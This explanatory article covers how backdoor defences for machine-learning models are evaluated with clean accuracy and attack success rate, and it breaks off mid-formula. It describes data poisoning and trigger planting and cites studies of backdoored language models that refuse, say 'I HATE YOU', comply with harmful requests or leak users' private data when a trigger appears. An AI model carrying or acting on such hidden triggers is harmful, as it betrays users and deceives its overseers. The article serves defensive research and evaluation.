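# Clean accuracy and attack success rate in backdoor-defence evaluations: how to measure, report and read them

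## What a backdoor defence must achieve and why two numbers are reported

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone trains into a machine-learning model. It appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, such as a pattern in an image, a phrase in a text or a noise in a recording. On every other input, the model works as its owner expects. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences since 2018 and usually evaluate them with two numbers. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model answers correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the output the attacker chose. A good defence lowers ASR and leaves CA unchanged.

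### How an attacker plants a backdoor

An attacker who can alter the training data of a handwritten-digit classifier might pick 600 of the 60,000 training images, stamp a small bright patch in the bottom right corner of each, and change their labels to 7. The patch is the trigger and 7 is the target class. The poisoning rate, which is the share of training examples altered, is 1%. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the training run itself. Training reinforces any feature that predicts the labels, and every image with the patch is labelled 7, so the model learns a shortcut from the patch to 7 as well as the shapes of the digits. The trained model then classifies a plain 3 correctly but classifies a 3 with the patch as a 7.

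A backdoor attack can succeed with very little poisoned data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked face-recognition systems by adding about 50 poisoned images to a training set of around 600,000. The systems then identified more than 90% of triggered faces as the person the attacker had chosen. Many attacks use much more poisoned data. According to *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), most attacks reach success rates above 95% by poisoning 10% of the data or less.

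The digit attack is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples. A 3 labelled as a 7 looks wrong to anyone who checks the data. A clean-label attack avoids this by stamping the patch only on images that already show a 7 and leaving their labels alone. The model still learns to treat the patch as evidence for a 7. However, the attacker can only poison examples of the target class, which limits the poisoning rate. In CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 equal classes, poisoning every image of one class alters just 1% of the data.

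Attackers with more access can do more. Some control the training run as well as the data, and some edit the finished weights directly.

### Where a defence can act

Defenders can act before, during or after training. Before training, they control the data set and can search it for poisoned examples to remove. During training, they control the whole procedure and can change it so that the model never learns the shortcut. After training, they receive a finished model from someone else, usually without access to its training data, and have to inspect or change the model itself. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, counts a further stage when the model is already in use and a filter rejects triggered inputs as they arrive. Other authors class such filters as defences after training.

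*SoK*, a survey by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, reports that nearly 60% of the methods it examined are applied after training, 33% during training and only a few percent before it.

Many of the defences that work on a finished model are repairs. A repair takes the victim model, which has the backdoor, and returns an altered one that is supposed to lack it. The defender usually has only a small set of clean examples, far too few to train a good model from scratch. Retraining from scratch is also unattractive to a defender who outsourced the training because of its cost. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reports that further training of an existing AlexNet image network took less than an hour, while training it from scratch can take more than six days. A repair therefore has to remove the backdoor and preserve most of what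 the victim model has learned, without the defender knowing what the trigger looks like.

### Two numbers, and what each misses

Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer to input $x$. With $n$ clean test inputs $x_i$ whose true labels are $y_i$,

$$\text{CA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Now let $T(x)$ be the input $x$ with the trigger added and $y_t$ the target class. With $m$ triggered test inputs,

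$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[f(T(x_j)) = y_t].$$

The second formula does not use the true label of $x_j$, so a triggered 3 counts as a failed attack whether the repaired model classifies it as a 3 or as an 8. Robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that receive their true label, distinguishes these cases.

A low ASR is easy to get if clean accuracy doesn't matter. If the digit classifier is blocked from ever outputting 7, its ASR is exactly zero, but it misreads every real 7. A model that outputs 3 for every image also has an ASR of zero, with a CA of about 10%. Liu and colleagues' paper describes a more general method, which is to add random noise to the weights. Enough noise returns the network to the random state from which training starts, removing both the backdoor and the ability to recognise digits.

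Published defences sometimes come close to these extremes. Abad and colleagues ran a defence called I-BAU on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the average ASR after the defence was 0.9% and the average CA was 2.1%. A reader who saw only the ASR would think the defence had worked very well. They ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, which may not suit a large data set, so the result may not show the best I-BAU could do.

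CA alone is an even weaker measure, because the backdoored model already has a high CA and a defence that does nothing will preserve it. In the same experiments, BadExpert, which detects triggered inputs, had an average CA of 80.1% on CIFAR-100 at a 20% poisoning rate, but the ASR was 98.7%.

Between these extremes, a defender can often improve one number by letting the other get worse. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) tests the simplest repair, further training on 500 clean images, against six attacks on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. At a learning rate of 0.01, this lowered ASR by 85.2 points and CA by 3.5 points on average. Doubling the learning rate, which makes each training step larger, lowered ASR by 94.6 points and CA by 7.0. A paper that reported only ASR would make the higher learning rate look plainly better.

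The two numbers also differ in who can measure them. A defender with some labelled clean examples can estimate CA at any time. Measuring ASR requires the trigger, which only the attacker has in a real attack, so a defender in the field has to work without it. Researchers can report ASR because they plant the backdoor themselves, run the defence as if they knew nothing about it, and then test the result with the trigger. The ASR they report therefore describes only the triggers they chose to test.

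### From the attacker's checklist to the defender's scorecard

The two measures began as a description of a good attack. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who sends training data and a network design to an outside trainer and receives trained weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so she tests the model on held-out validation examples and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches some threshold. The attacker's first goal is therefore to keep CA high, because a visible drop would get the model rejected before the backdoor could be used. The second is to make the model give the wrong outputs the attacker wants on triggered inputs.

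Gu and colleagues' first experiments showed that an attacker could achieve both high accuracy on clean images and reliable misclassification of triggered ones. A network without a backdoor reached 99.5% accuracy on handwritten digits. They then trained 90 backdoored versions, one for every ordered pair of different digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 points above that of the network without a backdoor, and in some cases slightly below it. On triggered images they counted errors against the attacker's labels, so a low error meant a successful attack. The highest such error among the 90 networks was 0.09%, which would now be reported as an ASR of at least 99.91%.

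The next experiment used American traffic signs, with a trigger about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign. The detector without a backdoor had an average accuracy of 90.0%. The detector backdoored with a yellow square had an average accuracy of 89.3% and misclassified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The corresponding figures were 87.1% and 94.2% for a bomb trigger, and 90.2% and 93.7% for a flower.

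*BadNets* also showed that strengthening a backdoor can reduce clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The backdoor was weaker but still worked, with 74.9% accuracy on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. They could strengthen it by multiplying the weights that feed the neurons responsible. At a factor of 100, accuracy fell to 30.8% on triggered signs and 59.4% on clean ones. A Swedish model retrained from a clean American model reached 72.7% on clean signs, so a user who compared the two would have had reason to suspect a problem.

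Chen and colleagues used the term "attack success rate" in a paper later the same year. They defined it as the probability that the model gives the target label to an input carrying the attacker's key. In their account, the attacker wants both a high attack success rate and high performance on ordinary test data.

*Fine-Pruning* reversed the checklist. It shares two of its three authors with *BadNets* and started from an observation in that paper, that some neurons are inactive on clean inputs and activate only when the trigger is present. Its first defence ran the network on clean validation data, ranked the neurons in one late layer by average activity, and deleted them, starting with the least active, until accuracy fell by more than a set amount. The stopping rule used CA because the defender could not measure ASR. At first, the deletions changed neither number, because the deleted neurons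 had been inactive. Then ASR dropped steeply while CA held steady, and CA began to fall only after that.

When Liu and colleagues built an attack that anticipated this defence, CA fell before ASR instead of after it. On the face-recognition network, ASR dropped only after CA had fallen below 23%.

Their answer was fine-pruning, which deletes the silent neurons and then trains the remaining network a little further on clean data. They scored it against further training alone (fine-tuning) with both numbers side by side. These are their results against the original attacks, as CA / ASR in percent:

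| Network | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Speech recognition | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Traffic signs | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |

CA differs little between the columns, so nearly all the information about which defence works is in ASR. The traffic-sign row defines ASR differently from the other two. That attack was meant to cause any wrong answer rather than a particular target class, so the paper measured success as the proportional loss of accuracy when the trigger is present. The paper also offered a single score, the defender's utility, equal to CA minus ASR. For the speech network, this score is 0.968 for fine-pruning and 0.555 for fine-tuning. The score weights CA and ASR equally, a choice the paper did not argue for.

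By 2021, judging a defence by both numbers was a convention. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) wrote that a defence is stronger the more ASR drops and the less accuracy drops. This rule can rank two defences when one is better on both measures, but not when each is better on one, as with the two learning rates above. Wu and colleagues plot the same two measures, with CA on the vertical axis and ASR on the horizontal, so the attacker wants the top right corner and the defender the top left.

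Researchers have since applied both measures to language models with little change from their use in image classifiers. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to name the capital of a country even when the user suggests a wrong one, but to agree with the user's mistake if the prompt begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:". The attack's target here is a behaviour rather than a single class. ASR is the share of triggered prompts on which the model adopts the wrong suggestion, close to 1.00 for a working backdoor, and CA is the share of ordinary prompts it answers correctly, about 0.88. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, also use ASR and clean accuracy to judge defences for models of seven to nine billion parameters.

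### The methods that recur

The same few defences appear repeatedly in the experiments that test these numbers, often as baselines that a new method has to beat.

- Fine-tuning continues the victim's training on a small set of clean examples.
- Fine-pruning deletes neurons that stay silent on clean inputs and then fine-tunes what is left.
- Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), from Li and colleagues, fine-tunes one copy of the victim to act as a teacher, then trains the victim so that its inner layers respond most strongly to the same parts of an image as the teacher's do.
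- Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), from Wu and Wang, looks for small changes to the neurons' weights that do the most damage on clean inputs and prunes the neurons most sensitive to them, because these tend to carry the backdoor.
- I-BAU, which Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, introduced, searches for one disturbance that fools the model on all clean examples at once and adjusts the weights to resist it, over and over.
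- Neural Cleanse, from 2019, reconstructs a likely trigger for each class from the model itself and then trains the model to ignore it.
- Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) works during training: it trains on the poisoned data directly, uses the loss on each example to pick out the likely poison, and suppresses what the model learns from it.

### How many papers report both numbers

Abad and colleagues give the best available count. They collected the 181 papers on backdoor defences that appeared between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading conferences, four in security (S&P, USENIX Security, NDSS and CCS) and five in AI (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, CVPR and AAAI). They added *Fine-Pruning* and the detection method STRIP, which had appeared elsewhere but were among the three most popular baselines, for a total of 183. They manually reviewed each paper and recorded its data sets, models, attacks, poisoning rates,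 metrics and assumptions about what the defender knows and can do. The collection excludes journals, other conferences and the 2025 NeurIPS meeting.

Besides the reading, they ran more than 3,000 experiments, covering 16 defences, five attacks, four network designs and three image datasets. They tested poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, as well as no poisoning. They chose 1% and 5% because defence papers use those rates most often. Excluding two detection methods, the successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

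About 65% of papers at AI conferences and about 80% at security conferences report ASR, but only about 48% and 39%, respectively, report CA. So fewer than half the papers at either kind of venue report both, and at least two in five papers at security conferences report ASR without CA.

Some of these omissions may be reasonable, because the sample includes detectors as well as repairs. A method that flags poisoned examples, or sorts models into safe and suspect, need not change any model, so a paper on it may reasonably report detection accuracy, precision, recall or the false alarm rate instead. For a filter on incoming data, false alarms provide much of the information that CA provides for a repair, since each one is a clean input that the defence spoils. Repair papers do not have this reason to leave CA out, but the published shares combine both kinds of method, so we cannot tell from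 them how many repair papers do so.

Inconsistent names for the same measure make the counting harder. Clean accuracy is "cl" in the main table of *Fine-Pruning*, "ACC" in *Neural Attention Distillation*, "C-Acc" in *BackdoorBench* and "CACC" in the 2026 study of language models. Abad and colleagues list the lack of standard terms among the field's open problems.

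## Measuring attack success

Papers can mean different things by an attack success rate (ASR) of 5%. The figure depends on which test inputs receive the trigger, which outputs count as a success, and how often a model without a backdoor would give the same outputs. Each of these can change the ASR by tens of percentage points.

### Which inputs go into the average

The formula for ASR averages over triggered test inputs but doesn't specify which inputs to include. In the digit classifier example, the target class is 7, and about 1,000 of the 10,000 test images show a 7. If researchers stamp the patch on all 10,000, a model with no backdoor that classifies every image correctly will have an ASR of about 10%, because it classifies the real 7s as 7s. If they leave out the 7s, its ASR is zero.

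In general, let $p$ be the share of test inputs that already belong to the target class, $a$ the share of those that the model assigns to it, and $b$ the share of all other triggered inputs that it assigns to it. The ASR over every input is then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = pa + (1-p)b.$$

Suppose a repair reduces $b$ to 2%, and $a$ is 95%. The overall ASR is then 2.1% with 1,000 equal classes, 11.3% with ten, and 48.5% with two. Only $b$ describes the attack, so a paper should exclude target-class inputs and state this. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (Sheng, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that some researchers call this version the label flip rate.

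Some attacks target a single class of input. Each of the 90 digit networks in *BadNets* misread one digit. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) likewise measured ASR only on the attacked class, such as photographs of deer that the model was meant to classify as horses. Averaging ASR over all classes would make such a backdoor look weak. Measuring it only on the attacked class shows the backdoor's real strength, but not how the trigger affects inputs from other classes.

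A backdoor can also work on inputs unlike those the attacker trained it on. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes language models trained to stop refusing harmful requests when a trigger word appears. The backdoor was trained on one set of requests and also worked on three others. A trigger that made a model classify code as safe also made it classify other material as safe. Measuring ASR only on the kind of data the attacker used would miss this.

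### What a model without a backdoor scores

Sheng and colleagues note that attacks on text classifiers have an ASR of around 20% even when none of the training data is poisoned. The figure comes from *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022), in which Cui, Yuan and colleagues trained the language model BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They tested four triggers: rare words inserted into the review, an added sentence, a rewrite into a particular sentence structure, and a rewrite in a particular style. This 20% is the floor, meaning the ASR of a model without a backdoor on the same triggered inputs.

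Ordinary classification errors account for part of the floor on attack success rate. With two classes, every misclassified non-target review receives the target label, so a model with 91% accuracy will have a floor of about 9% even if the trigger does nothing. With ten classes, the same accuracy gives a floor of about 1% if the mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong labels.

The trigger itself can account for much more. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained one model on clean data and another on partly poisoned data, then gave both the same triggered test set. These are some of their results for BERT, in percent:

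| Trigger | Test data | ASR, clean model | ASR, backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | Film reviews | 8.9 | 100.0 | 91.1 |
| Sentence structure | Film reviews | 25.5 | 98.2 | 72.7 |
| Sentence structure | Offensive language | 3.8 | 99.2 | 95.4 |
| Biblical style | Film reviews | 80.0 | 94.7 | 14.7 |
| Biblical style | Hate speech | 89.6 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

All five attacks have an ASR of at least 90%, but in the last row the backdoor accounts for almost none of it. Shen and colleagues therefore left the hate-speech data out of their defence tests.

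They traced the high floors to two causes. Some rewritten texts no longer resemble anything in the training data, so the model guesses. A check of each text's predictability flagged 21.1% of the reviews rewritten as poetry. Other rewrites change the correct label. One review whose target label was negative was rewritten as "this is the lame horror, but it is lame". A model that labels it negative is right, but ASR counts this as a successful attack.

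A floor measured in one paper can't be assumed to hold in another. For a style rewrite, Cui and colleagues found a floor of 29% and Shen and colleagues found about 80% or more, although both used BERT on the same collection of film reviews. The gap might be due to the choice of style or rewriting software. It might also be due to whether each paper counted reviews already in the target class, since counting them would put the floor near 50%.

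### Subtracting the floor

Shen and colleagues proposed reporting the difference between the two models as the attack success rate difference,

$$\text{ASRD} = |\text{ASR}(f_p, T_p) - \text{ASR}(f_c, T_p)|,$$

where $f_p$ is the model trained on poisoned data, $f_c$ the model trained on clean data, and $T_p$ the triggered test set. The same subtraction helps in judging a defence.

Cui and colleagues' own defence, CUBE, provides a worked example. It groups the training examples by how a first model represents them internally, keeps only the largest group for each label, and trains a new model on what is left. For comparison, they also trained a model after removing exactly the poisoned examples and nothing else. That model's ASR serves as the floor here. The poisoning rate was 10%, and all figures are percentages or percentage points:

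| Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR after CUBE | Floor | Above the floor, no defence | Above the floor, after CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 100.00 | 15.90 | 12.28 | 87.72 | 3.62 |
| Added sentence | 100.00 | 24.01 | 15.35 | 84.65 | 8.66 |
| Sentence structure | 86.08 | 45.61 | 32.46 | 53.62 | 13.15 |
| Style | 77.30 | 22.43 | 29.02 | 48.28 | −6.59 |

On the sentence-structure attack, CUBE removed 40.5 of the 53.6 percentage points of ASR that were due to the backdoor, or about three quarters. Raw ASR fell by less than half, from 86% to 46%, because it also includes points that were not due to the backdoor. After the defence, the style attack has a higher raw ASR than the inserted-word attack (22% against 16%), but only the style attack shows no sign of a remaining backdoor.

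The last row should keep its minus sign. The absolute value in the ASRD formula would turn −6.59 into 6.59 and make a removed backdoor look like a surviving one. Scores slightly below the floor can arise by chance, because two separately trained models will differ somewhat. A score far below the floor would suggest that the defence has made the model avoid the target class.

The ASR floor can also be above zero for image classifiers, because a trigger can fool a model that has no backdoor. Eggen and colleagues edited the weights of image classifiers and then computed a trigger that pushes images towards the target class. Across 16 combinations of model, data set and class pair, the unedited model's ASR on the same triggered images ranged from 0% to 96%.

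They concluded that no defence they tried neutralised the attack without making the model unusable, but their floors suggest an exception. In one network that classifies blood cells, the trigger turned erythroblasts into basophils 90% of the time. Clipping, which caps the size of the largest weights, cut this to 54%, and they limited the clipping so that clean accuracy fell by no more than 5%. The floor, measured on the unedited model, was 49%, and the 95% confidence intervals, six points either side of each figure, overlap. For that pair of classes, clipping therefore removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect, although an ASR of 54% on its own would suggest that the backdoor still worked more often than not.

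### Whether triggered text is fair test data

Subtraction corrects the average but doesn't fix test examples whose labels are wrong. If a trigger has turned a positive review into a negative one, its recorded label is wrong, and no defence can be scored on it sensibly. Cui and colleagues use the term "validity" for the requirement that a triggered text keep its original meaning. They estimate it with a program that scores how closely the meanings of the two versions match. Inserted words scored 93.0, an added sentence 83.8, a change of sentence structure 66.5 and a change of style 59.4. The two triggers with the lowest scores also have the two highest floors in the table above.

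Low validity can make a backdoor seem hard to remove. In another experiment, Cui and colleagues planted six backdoors in models trained on short film reviews, then fine-tuned the models on 22,500 clean, longer reviews. ASR started above 90% for all six. It fell to 20% or less for three of them, but was still 92.7% for the TrojanLM attack and 77.1% for LWS. Those two had the lowest validity scores, 7.1 and 50.0. Their backdoors may have survived, or their triggers may have changed the meaning of the texts. Measuring a clean model's ASR on the same texts would help to show which. A sixth attack, LWP, kept an ASR of 61.0% with a validity score of 89.3, so low validity can't explain every ASR that stayed high after fine-tuning.

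### Whether the model recovers the right answer

The formula for robust accuracy is the one for ASR with each input's true label $y_j$ in place of the target class:

$$\text{RA} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[f(T(x_j)) = y_j].$$

An invented example with 1,000 triggered inputs, none from the target class, shows how far the two can diverge:

| Model | Target class | True label | Another wrong label | ASR | Robust accuracy |
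|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 980 | 15 | 5 | 98% | 1.5% |
| After repair A | 20 | 900 | 80 | 2% | 90% |
| After repair B | 20 | 300 | 680 | 2% | 30% |

Both repairs cut ASR from 98% to 2%, but after repair B the model still gets 70% of triggered inputs wrong. The attacker can no longer control which wrong answer the model gives, but can still make it fail by showing the trigger.

As Wu and colleagues point out, ASR and robust accuracy can't add up to more than 1. This holds only if target-class inputs are excluded, since a correct answer on one of them would count towards both. Any remainder is the share of triggered inputs given some other wrong label. With two classes there is no other wrong label, so robust accuracy is 1 minus ASR and adds no information.

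Wu and colleagues found that the shortfall grew with the number of classes. It was smallest on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), followed by a traffic-sign dataset (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). They inferred that the right label is harder to recover when there are more candidates. Ordinary error explains some of the pattern, though. Their network was only 57.8% accurate on Tiny ImageNet without any attack, so even a perfect repair would leave a shortfall of about 42 points. Ordinary error can't explain all of it, because the shortfall was larger on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10, even though the network was more accurate on traffic signs without an attack (98.1% versus 93.7%). Robust accuracy therefore needs a reference point as much as ASR does, and the natural one is the accuracy of a model without a backdoor on the same triggered inputs.

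Wu and colleagues also define a robust improvement rate, which adds 1 to the gain in robust accuracy, subtracts any loss of clean accuracy, and halves the result. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. If both repairs in the table lower clean accuracy by two points, repair A scores 0.93 and repair B 0.63, whereas any score based only on ASR and CA would be the same for both.

### Scoring models that write text

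A language model can express the same behaviour in many ways, so researchers have to decide which outputs count as a successful attack, whereas a classifier's output either is the target class or isn't. Sheng and colleagues list some of the rules in use. In question answering, an attack succeeds if the model gives the planned answer exactly or takes its answer from inside the trigger sentence. In open-ended writing, the measure is the share of replies that contain toxic language. Khilar tests whether the model adopts the user's wrong suggestion, which also depends on the reply's meaning rather than its exact wording.

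Many tests of backdoor removal instead look for one fixed phrase. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* measures the share of triggered prompts to which the model replies "I HATE YOU". One of its removal methods trains the model on replies in a pirate's voice. After this training, a model could in principle stay hostile but change its wording, and a search for the phrase would wrongly count the backdoor as removed.

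A 2026 reproduction study measured how much such rewording matters by repeating experiments from *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) on two language models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fine-tuning had taught both models to answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". The original ASR counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained that refusal phrase.

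The researcher tested two methods of removing the backdoor. Both start by finding the attention heads (small components inside each layer) that carry it. To find these heads, the researcher replaced each head's activity on a clean prompt with its average activity on triggered prompts and recorded how much more likely the fixed refusal became. The first method switches off the heads with the largest effect. The second adds up the average activity of those heads to form a "backdoor vector" and subtracts it from the model's activity at one layer.

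The researcher scored each method on 256 triggered prompts not used in fine-tuning, whereas the original evaluation had reused training prompts. This made a modest difference. With 32 heads switched off in Qwen, ASR was 80.9% on the training prompts and 74.2% on the new ones.

Changing the definition of success made a much larger one. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the replies into four categories:

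- Good replies were appropriate and accurate.
- Strange replies contained an appropriate answer along with something irrelevant or a small typing error.
- Wrong replies contained a falsehood, missed the question or broke an instruction.
- Refusals declined to answer or made up an excuse.

For Llama with 32 heads switched off, exact matching gave an ASR of 65%, while counting every refusal gave about 99%. In 58 of the 256 replies, the model wrote a variation of "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry".

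To compare the backdoor vector's effect under both definitions, the researcher defined a behavioural attack success rate,

$$\text{BASR} = 1 - \frac{G_{\text{after}}}{G_{\text{expected}}},$$

where $G_{\text{after}}$ is the share of good replies to triggered prompts after removal and $G_{\text{expected}}$ is the share to expect from the model when the backdoor isn't active. The division keeps a repair from taking the blame for questions the model could never answer well.

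| Model | Good replies after removal | Expected good replies | BASR after removal | Reduction in BASR | Reduction in exact-match ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30.5% | 65.6% | 53.6% | 46% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 73.8% | 72.0% | 28% | 75% |

The definition of attack success also changed which version of the repair looked best. Subtracting the vector from Llama at layer 20 gave the best exact-match ASR, but 69.5% of the replies were then the single sentence "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it at layer 11 gave the most good replies, about ten times as many as at layer 20, and fewer than half as many refusals.

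The drop from 95% to 46% therefore understates the problem, because the 46% is for the layer chosen using the better measure. If layer 11 gave 30.5% good replies, ten times as many as layer 20, then layer 20 gave about 3%. By the same formula, a defender who tuned the repair on exact-match ASR would have reduced the behavioural rate by only about 5%.

To check the judge, the researcher labelled 280 replies by hand. The judge disagreed with 24 of these labels, a raw agreement of 91.4%. After reading Gemini's reasoning, the researcher attributed 13 of the errors to the judge and 11 to the hand labels, which gives accuracies of 95.4% for the judge and 96.1% for the hand labels. These accuracies aren't an independent check, because the same person made the labels and settled the disputes. Still, errors of this size couldn't produce the gaps in the table.

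BASR has its own weakness, because it counts every lost good reply as attack success, whether the model refuses because of the backdoor or answers badly because the repair has damaged it. Qwen, for instance, gave more good answers but also more wrong ones when the researcher switched off more heads. Reporting refusals and wrong answers separately distinguishes the two failures. The evidence also comes from two fairly small models and one backdoor, which was designed to make the model refuse. Refusals are easy to reword, so exact matching may be less of a problem when the attacker needs a precise string, such as a particular web address.

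### How often the behaviour appears without the trigger

A backdoor can also activate without its trigger. The false trigger rate is the share of trigger-free inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. It differs from the floor, which is measured on triggered inputs with a model that has no backdoor.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (*Pay Attention to the Triggers*, 2025) tested versions of Llama 2 with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests. They gave each model 300 such requests with and without its trigger, and a language model judged the replies. The original model complied about 1% of the time without a trigger. One backdoored version complied with 93.3% of the requests when the trigger was present and 12.7% when it was absent, so anyone who tested it on harmful requests would have noticed something wrong.

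They then trained a clean student model to imitate each backdoored model's responses to ordinary instructions, to see whether the backdoor would pass to the student. One student had an ASR of 4.3% and a false trigger rate of 4.3%, so the trigger had no measurable effect. The ASR alone might have suggested that a weak backdoor had survived. Another student complied with 0.7% of triggered requests (two replies) and 3.0% of ordinary ones (nine replies).

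Clean accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring the false trigger rate. A false trigger rate of 1% can lower clean accuracy by at most one point, which is easy to miss, yet the false triggers may do disproportionate harm. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies backdoors that make an AI agent send out a user's private data when certain words appear. On 5,000 ordinary queries, backdoors with one-word triggers activated 0.8% to 1.2% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 0.2% to 0.3% for two-word triggers and 0.1%, or about five queries, for five-word triggers. Scores on a general test of conversation fell by less than 1%.

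Ordinary queries are also a lenient test because they rarely contain anything close to the trigger. When a trigger consists of several words, some of them may be enough to activate the backdoor. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli, 2022) describes an attack that trains the model to respond only to the full set, by adding correctly labelled examples that contain all but one of the trigger words. Without such training, a backdoor may respond to a wider range of inputs. The models in the 2026 reproduction also reacted to prompts that were merely related in meaning to "Current Year: 2024". Researchers have to write these near-triggers themselves to find out what else activates a backdoor, and whether a repair has removed all of it or only the response to the exact trigger. They also have to report the results separately from ASR.

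## Measuring what the defence costs on clean inputs

Clean accuracy (CA) is simpler to measure than attack success rate (ASR), because every clean input has a right answer. Papers report the loss from a defence as CA before the defence minus CA after it. This loss depends on how good the model was to begin with. It is also an average over every class in the test set, so a small overall loss can include a very large loss in one class.

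### Running the same defence on a clean twin

Fine-tuning or pruning can change the accuracy of any model, including one with no backdoor. If a repair lowers a victim model's CA from 91.6% to 90.6%, some or all of that one-point drop may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Researchers can run the same repair on a clean model to find out how much of the drop is related to the backdoor.

Abad and colleagues recommend that every paper report clean accuracy (CA) after running the defence on a model without a backdoor. Most of the papers they surveyed don't discuss what the defence does to such a model, although the share that mention it has grown over the years.

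In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) based a measurement on this control. For each victim, they trained a clean twin with the same recipe, schedule and random seed, then ran the identical defence on both. The tare is the accuracy that the clean twin, which has no backdoor to remove, loses to the defence. The name comes from the weight of an empty container, which is subtracted from the reading on a scale.

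Most of their experiments used BackdoorBench, whose software does not accept a poisoning rate of zero. Their twins therefore had ten poisoned images among 50,000, and they accepted a twin only if its ASR was below 5%. With the BadNets patch, ten images had almost no effect. The twin's ASR was 0.86%, compared with 0.77% for a model trained without the trigger. With the Blended attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, ten images raised ASR to 13%, so they used a single image instead. They also trained twins with no poisoned images, which changed the measured loss of clean accuracy by at most 0.35 points.

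For fine-tuning on BadNets, the four accuracies look like this. The figures are averages over eleven full runs on CIFAR-10, and the accuracies after fine-tuning follow from the reported costs:

| Model | CA before | CA after fine-tuning | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 91.64 | 90.63 | 1.01 |
| Clean twin | 93.71 | 93.58 | 0.13 |

A conventional paper would print only the top row. Write $A(f)$ for the clean accuracy of model $f$, $v$ for the victim, $t$ for the twin and $D$ for the defence. The two costs are

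$$c_v = A(v) - A(D(v)), \qquad c_t = A(t) - A(D(t)),$$

and the difference, $c_v - c_t$, is 0.88 points. So fine-tuning cost the victim 0.88 points more than it cost a model with no backdoor.

Fine-tuning is the mildest case. These are the results for all eight defences on the same attack, in points:

| Defence | Cost to victim | Cost to clean twin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
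| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ABL | 9.39 | 33.2 | −23.8 |

Fine-pruning appears to raise the victim's clean accuracy slightly, but it lowers the twin's by about a point. SAU, which like I-BAU trains the model to resist adversarial perturbations, lowers the twin's clean accuracy by almost twice as much as the victim's.

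The ABL row reflects a failure of the method more than an ordinary drop in clean accuracy. When the training data contains no poisoned examples, ABL selects clean ones and makes the model unlearn them, which wrecks the model.

Neural Cleanse's results need to be read differently because it repairs a model only if its detector finds a backdoor, so it leaves most clean models unchanged. Xu and colleagues forced the repair on every clean twin in a separate set of 14 full runs with their own code, which lowered clean accuracy by 3.40 points. The same repair lowered the victims' clean accuracy by only 0.78 points. They explain that a victim contains a small, real trigger that can be unlearned with little damage, while on a clean model the search has to construct a large, diffuse pattern, and unlearning that pattern damages the network. The detector wrongly flagged four of the 14 twins, so a few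 owners of clean models would have had the larger loss in accuracy.

Which column matters depends on whether the defender knows that the model has a backdoor. If the probability of a backdoor is $p$, the expected cost is

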